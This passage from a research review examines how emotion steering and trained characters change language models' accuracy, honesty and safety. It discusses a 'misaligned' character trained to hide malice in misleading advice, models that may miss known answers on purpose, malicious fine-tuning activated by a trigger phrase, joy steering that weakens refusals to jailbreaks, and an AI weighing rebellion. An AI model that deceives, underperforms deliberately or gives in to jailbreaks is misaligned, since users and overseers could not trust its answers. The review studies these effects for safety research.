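Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a blend close to hostility, adding pride, self-confidence, eagerness, defiance and contempt, and subtracting compassion, guilt and love. It lowered the score by 2.7 points, with an interval that excludes zero. But the combined push was more than twice as large as those for the single emotions, and eagerness and self-confidence are hardly hostile.

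### Fear and the threshold for raising an alarm

A fearful model might raise more alarms because it has become worse at telling danger from safety, or because it now needs less evidence before it raises one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of real hazards that the model flags and F the share of safe cases that it flags by mistake. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

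d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how well a model separates hazards from safe cases, such as dangerous buildings from safe ones. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it flags a case as a hazard.

| Situation | Dangerous buildings flagged | Safe buildings flagged | d′ | c | Correct out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
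| High threshold | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 148 |
| Middle threshold | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 168 |
| Low threshold | 98 | 50 | 2 | −1 | 148 |
| Middle threshold, weaker discrimination | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 138 |

The first three models discriminate equally well. Making them more fearful raises the first model's accuracy and lowers the second's, but doesn't change how well either discriminates. Only the fourth model has lost ability. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a model has a badly placed threshold or discriminates less well.

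In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) applied this analysis to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Zhou built a fear direction from photographs of frightening scenes, excluding any that showed disasters or damaged buildings, and added it while the model assessed 65 buildings.

Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings (27.0%) and none of the other 28. With the fear direction, it flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings (75.7%) and 10 of the others, and the number of buildings it classified correctly rose from 38 to 46. The threshold c fell from 1.354 to −0.161, and d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028. A happiness direction applied in the same way did not significantly change how many unsafe buildings the model caught.

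Fear clearly moved the threshold, but the fall in discrimination is doubtful. A random direction of the same length lowered d′ by 0.599, slightly more than fear did. The d′ before steering also depends on the model having made no false alarms. With Zhou's small-sample correction, a single false alarm would have put it at about 1.03, the same as under fear. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that fear damages discrimination more than any other steering vector of that length.

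The word "threshold" describes the model's decisions, but the cause may lie in an earlier step. The model first wrote a description of each building and then used it to choose a rating. Steering the model only while it wrote the description produced 94% of the effect on unsafe buildings, while steering it only while it chose the rating produced almost none. Fear therefore changed the ratings mainly by changing what the model reported seeing in the photographs. Zhou also tried sadness, but every strength tested made the model unusable, so it is unknown whether other negative emotions would have the same effect.

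### When negative emotion helps

Positive emotions also have drawbacks. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards joy and anger and tested its safety, truthfulness, fairness and handling of private information. Joy made the model refuse less and comply more often with attempts to get round its safety training. It also made the model's answers more biased and the model less aware of privacy. Inducing joy through prompting instead of steering also made the model less safe.

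Anger made the model's language more toxic but had little effect on the measures of bias. It slightly improved the model's resistance to leaking private information, possibly because angry replies were shorter and more often refusals. Anger and joy both made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a question, which is the result closest to a loss of knowledge.

Most of these tests measure a model's behavior rather than its ability to reason. Angry replies, like withdrawn ones, might also be less accurate because they are terse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did rule out garbled text as an explanation by keeping only steering methods that scored at least 4 out of 5 for fluency.

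Negative emotion has also improved accuracy. In *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model answers a question about an image, and a second model judges the answer. If the second model rejects it, the first model tries again with a short emotional message placed before the question. The second model then chooses between the two answers. Scores improved on all four kinds of tests, which covered safety, hallucination, perception and reasoning.

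The gains varied widely. On a perception test with questions about matched pairs of images, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 18.7% to 26.0% and Qwen2-VL from 41.3% to 45.3%. On five reasoning tests, the two models gained between 0 and 2.5 points. Qwen2-VL gained about 30 points on a hallucination test, but it had started barely above chance, apparently because it gave the same answer to almost every question.

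Such gains might be due to the second model rather than to emotion. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a safety test by changing the message that LLaVA-1.5 received before its second attempt.

| Message before the second attempt | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| No second attempt | 71.6% |
| No emotional message | 69.1% |
| A statement that the answer matters to the user's career | 54.4% |
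| A calm, positive emotion | 49.5% |
| A plain request to review the answer | 48.6% |
| A subdued, negative emotion | 31.2% |

The subdued, negative message worked much better than the plain request, while the calm, positive one worked about equally well. This agrees with Sun's finding that low arousal and negative valence both make refusal more likely. The researchers ran these controls only on safety, where fewer successful attacks mean more caution, so the small gains in reasoning could come from a second attempt and another model picking the better answer.

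Negative wording lowered accuracy in *TEMPER* but accompanied higher accuracy in the self-correction experiments, and the placement of the emotion may explain the difference. In *TEMPER*, Dokme and colleagues put it in the problem itself, where it competed with the quantities the model needed. In the self-correction experiments, the emotional message was separate from the question and came only after another model had found fault with the first answer.

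## Characters trained into the weights

A steering vector usually pushes a model the same way at every token, even when the model is doing arithmetic. Training can be more selective, because the examples can show an anxious or hostile character that still adds correctly. If negative traits reduce capability more than positive ones only because steering acts on every token, the difference should disappear when the model learns the traits through training. Some of the difference should remain if negative traits can't be fully separated from the model's reasoning.

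### From a written constitution to a default character

The character training that Maiya and colleagues developed starts from a written constitution. A student model first learns to favour the answer of a teacher that follows the constitution, y⁺, over its own ordinary answer, y⁻. The method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

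Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when the in-character answer gains probability relative to the ordinary one, so the student learns any way the two answers differ, even when the difference is not part of the character.

In the second stage, the student trains on its own reflections and its conversations with itself. Because the student wrote this text, this stage largely avoids the unfamiliar wording that contributes to the safety tax.

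The trained characters were strong enough to make a capability test meaningful. In one check, the original model wrote a first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier identified the persona from this second reply with an F1 score (where 1 means no mistakes) of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A judge model also rated the trained characters more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on which model was trained.

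### A character told to mislead

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their characters on standard benchmarks. The loving character is gentle and supportive, the flourishing one tells hard truths for humanity's benefit, and the misaligned one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The table shows their percentage accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

| Character | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, ARC | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC |
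| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.4 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| Loving | 65.3 | 58.4 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Flourishing | 64.1 | 56.0 | 74.2 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| Misaligned | 53.9 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 49.3 |

The two benevolent characters lost at most 3.3 points on MMLU, about one standard error. The misaligned character lost 13.5 points on Llama but only 0.6 on Qwen. Refusals can't explain the drop on Llama, because the scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options.

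Maiya and colleagues suggest that the misaligned Llama's low scores may be the intended behaviour, because its constitution calls for advice that "may ultimately mislead" and many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions. That would weaken Llama's apparent support for the hypothesis that negative traits reduce capability more. The losses fit this explanation, since the misaligned Llama lost 17.3 points on ARC and 11.8 on TruthfulQA, but only about 4 each on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test common sense more than factual recall. The misaligned Qwen lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA while its MMLU score hardly moved. The loving Qwen also lost 7.3 points on TruthfulQA, so malice doesn't account for all of the misaligned Qwen's loss.

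An accuracy score alone can't separate deliberate errors from forgetting. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. If it deliberately misses a share s of the ones it knows, its accuracy is

A = (1 − s)k + (1 − k)/4

If the original Llama misses no questions deliberately (s = 0), its 67.4% score means that it can answer k = 56.5% of the questions without guessing. The misaligned model's 53.9% could mean that it can still answer as many but deliberately misses 24% of them. It could also mean that k has fallen to 38.5%, a loss of about a third.

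The two explanations predict different scores as the character becomes stronger. A model that had forgotten everything would still score 25% by guessing, while one that deliberately missed every question it knew the answer to would score about 11%. Experimenters could amplify the character and see whether accuracy falls well below 25%. They would need to check that the model still uses all four letters, since a broken answer format can also produce very low scores. They could also instruct the trained model to drop the role. If accuracy returned to 67%, the model had kept the knowledge.

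### Malice without false answers

A character can be malicious without getting facts wrong. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on malicious answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers for each subject and was told to make the malice open. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on incorrect advice that came from earlier research and had no explicit character.

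The models trained on malicious answers became much more malicious, but their MMLU scores barely changed. The models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no malice by the same measure, yet their scores fell across subject areas. If malice itself reduced capability, the models trained on malicious answers should have had the larger drop in scores.

This may also explain why the misaligned Llama did so badly in the previous experiment. Its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, whereas Su and colleagues' instructions call for cruelty and don't mention false facts, so a model can follow them and still answer correctly.

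The comparison has some weaknesses. The malicious trait came through less strongly than two others in the same study, sycophancy and making things up, so a stronger version might have lowered scores more. The two datasets also came from different sources and may differ in style. And the malicious character may not be active when the model answers exam questions. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to be malicious only when a trigger phrase came first, and without the phrase the trait stayed near its usual level. Running MMLU with and without the trigger would show how the active character affects accuracy.

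Training on false answers may also teach a model character traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examines this with twenty sets of training text, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers passed the text through Qwen2.5 7B and measured how far the model's activations lay along several trait directions. Within each subject, the activations tended to lie further along the dishonesty direction as the text became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. They also lay further along the overconfidence direction at each higher level of wrongness in all four subjects.

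A model trained on false answers may therefore learn errors and a dishonest character together. But across all twenty sets, the dishonesty measure hardly predicted how misaligned the trained models became, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation for machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, was 0.78.

Small changes in the training data can affect capability even when the intended personality stays the same. The main method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to disagree with negative statements from a personality questionnaire. One variant added positive statements for the model to agree with, aiming for the same personality. Another reversed all the answers to train a disagreeable, careless and unstable personality. The main method preserved performance on a shortened version of MMLU at least 19% better than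 either variant. Adding positive statements also lowered the score, so the negative personality alone can't explain the reversed version's loss.

### Training a model to avoid risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) ran the closest test of caution. They trained four models to be cautious with money, computing power and other resources. They did this for safety, because an AI that dislikes gambles might accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than risk a rebellion.

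The constitution specifies the degree of caution with a utility function, which gives the value the model should place on gaining x dollars:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

The character values each extra dollar less than the one before. A coin flip between $100 and nothing has the same average utility as a guaranteed payment of about $38, so the model should prefer the flip to a sure $37 but not to a sure $39. The constitution also describes the character as "risk-averse, not timid" and instructs it to accept clearly good bets.

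Dhoot and colleagues trained adapters using the model's own answers to 960 open-ended situations. The token-by-token correction was much the same as in Fu and colleagues' safety training, but the constitution replaced the safety instruction.

They trained each model on twelve versions of the risk-averse constitution and, as a control, on a risk-seeking one. The table shows how often the models gave risk-averse answers to questions about their attitudes, with the twelve risk-averse versions averaged.

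| Model | Before training | Risk-averse character | Risk-seeking character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73% | 64% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 51% | 97% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53% | 81% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 97% | 3% |

For all four models, the risk-averse versions' average score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. GPQA scores rose for three of the four. The risk-seeking versions and two other controls scored in the same range as the risk-averse ones on both tests.

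Gemma-4-31B provides close to the fair comparison described in section 2. It started near the middle of the scale, and training moved it 46 points towards caution and 48 towards boldness, so it had about equal room to move in each direction. Neither the cautious nor the bold version lost noticeably more capability than the other. Qwen3.5-9B is a weaker test because its stated attitudes moved the wrong way, although its choices between gambles became more cautious.

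However, caution about resources is a narrow kind of caution. Exam questions involve no money, so the disposition may have had little chance to affect the model's answers. A model that doubted its own answers might behave quite differently on the same exam.

Caution could ruin the score on tasks where it was relevant. One risk-averse version of Gemma-4-31B turned down the gamble on all 64 problems where accepting was correct, while the original model accepted every time. When Dhoot and colleagues asked the risk-averse version how much of a budget to invest in a gamble, it typically answered zero and showed no working. On the same budget questions, a risk-averse Qwen3.8-27B typically wrote 2,451 tokens, compared with 735 before training. Caution can thus accompany much less working or much more, which could affect accuracy on any test that rewards step-by-step reasoning.

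The training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to 72%. Training the same model on an unrelated persona raised the rate to 53%, so part of the increase came from the training process rather than from caution.

### Big Five adapters

Steering experiments have given conflicting results on which poles of the Big Five reduce capability more. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) instead trained an adapter for each of the ten poles. They used a version of the character-training pipeline in which the teacher writes both the preferred and the rejected answer. Both answers share the teacher's general style, so the trait should be the main difference between them.

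An adapter's correction ΔW can be scaled like a steering vector:

W′ = W + sΔW

At s = 1 the model has the trained trait, and a larger s exaggerates it. A negative s pushes towards the opposite pole.

Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adapters preserved benchmark performance at moderate scales. They included adapters for high neuroticism, low agreeableness and low conscientiousness, so a model can become anxious, disagreeable or careless without losing much measured ability.

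When Baines and colleagues combined five adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy mostly held steady until the combined scale reached about 2, and was much more likely to fall beyond that. The loss depended on which adapters they combined, but they report no simple split between positive and negative traits. Larger models lost much less accuracy. Neuron-level steering also had weaker effects on reasoning in a larger model, so studies of small models may overstate how much traits reduce capability in current systems.

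The training process itself has side effects. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter still made Llama more likely to apologise when a user wrongly challenged a correct answer, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. The control adapter is therefore a better baseline than the untouched model, because differences between a trait adapter and the untouched model can include changes that any such training would cause.

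Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration, even desperation, when it repeatedly fails at an impossible puzzle. Lowering neuroticism reduced this frustration over eight turns, and raising it made the frustration worse. Because the puzzles had no solutions, the experiment doesn't show whether a calmer model reasons better.

An adapter for high agreeableness made Llama refuse more disguised harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A positive trait can therefore lower scores too, by making the model withhold answers. Combining this adapter with one for high conscientiousness kept the safety improvement and added few refusals of harmless requests.

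Training a model against a trait doesn't always have the opposite effects of training for it. Baines and colleagues also looked for traits in Llama's own conversations, without using the Big Five, and found factors they named initiative and epistemic caution. Adapters meant to raise initiative and adapters meant to lower it both reduced epistemic caution. Researchers who trained only for high initiative might wrongly conclude that initiative and caution are opposites.

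### Warm and cold versions of the same conversations

The best-known result on trained warmth points against the hypothesis. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations with the assistant's replies rewritten to be warmer, then tested them on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average.

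For three of the models, the researchers also rewrote the same replies in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Warmth still raised the error rate by 7.0 points after an adjustment for answer length, so shorter answers don't explain the increase.

Distance from the default character doesn't obviously explain the result either, because chat models are already fairly warm. But "cold" in this study means plain and businesslike, so the comparison shows that warmth reduced capability and provides little evidence about anxiety, suspicion or hostility.

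The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, which test general ability, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth changes how models trade accuracy against other aims in conversation. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, which fits this conclusion.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes these declines. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

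| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | −13.3 | −8.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies did at least as much damage on three of the four tests and nearly as much on the fourth. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between casual conversations and exam-style questions.

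Their control doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models did so well, since those models were also trained on conversations. The two studies used different amounts of data, and the original replies may differ from the cold rewrites in quality as well as tone. A direct test would be to train the same models separately on original, warm and cold replies to the same conversations.

When Shi and colleagues switched to 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, training on warm replies caused little loss of knowledge. Llama's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA didn't change, and its GSM8K score fell by one point. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%. The other two models lost 9 and 13 points. MASK had only 125 questions, so the smaller drops are uncertain, but Llama's is hard to attribute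 to chance. Warmth, like malice, can apparently make a model give answers it would otherwise identify as false.

### Adding the trait during training

Developers can also use a trait direction to keep a character out of the weights. In preventative steering, they add the direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. For example, if the training data would normally make a model more sycophantic, steering supplies the sycophancy during training, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. The trait then largely disappears when steering stops. Run-time steering instead subtracts the direction whenever the model answers.

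In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods while training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Training on new facts can make a model more likely to make things up, because new facts and invented ones are alike in that neither appeared in its earlier training. The researchers wrote 20 versions of each fact for training and tested the model on a different version.

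The table shows accuracy on the new facts. For both steering methods, the researchers used the strength that brought invented answers back to their original level.

| Training | Accuracy on new facts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then run-time steering | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Run-time steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it. Both methods made the model equally unlikely to invent facts, so that effect can't explain the extra loss from run-time steering. Some of the 56-point drop on new facts may be withheld answers, since steering a model away from inventing facts could also make it decline to state true ones.

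Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on ordinary medical answers. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and sycophancy and fabrication fell to nearly zero. The method can therefore make a model more restrained even when the training data don't teach bad traits.

A model's behaviour can change even when its MMLU score is stable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and applied preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

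Refusals changed far more. With hallucination data, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5 14B. The hallucination trait remained at 70% or above on all three. The hallucination direction thus seems to overlap with refusal, yet this shift had almost no effect on MMLU. Much of the change may have restored refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened.

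Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5 14B, for example, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench ended at its starting value.

Tang and colleagues also steered the original models at run time by subtracting the same directions. This pushed both traits below 6% and kept coherence above 89% in all but one case. The exception was Llama, whose coherence fell to 40% when it was steered away from hallucination at strength 3. A push towards factual caution can therefore make a model's writing much less coherent, but it doesn't always do so, since both Qwen models stayed coherent at the same nominal strength. The drop also doesn't show how much better preventative steering is, because Tang and colleagues used that method on models in which fine-tuning had already raised the traits to between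 89% and 100%. The two methods never reached equal levels of the trait, and each result comes from a single run.
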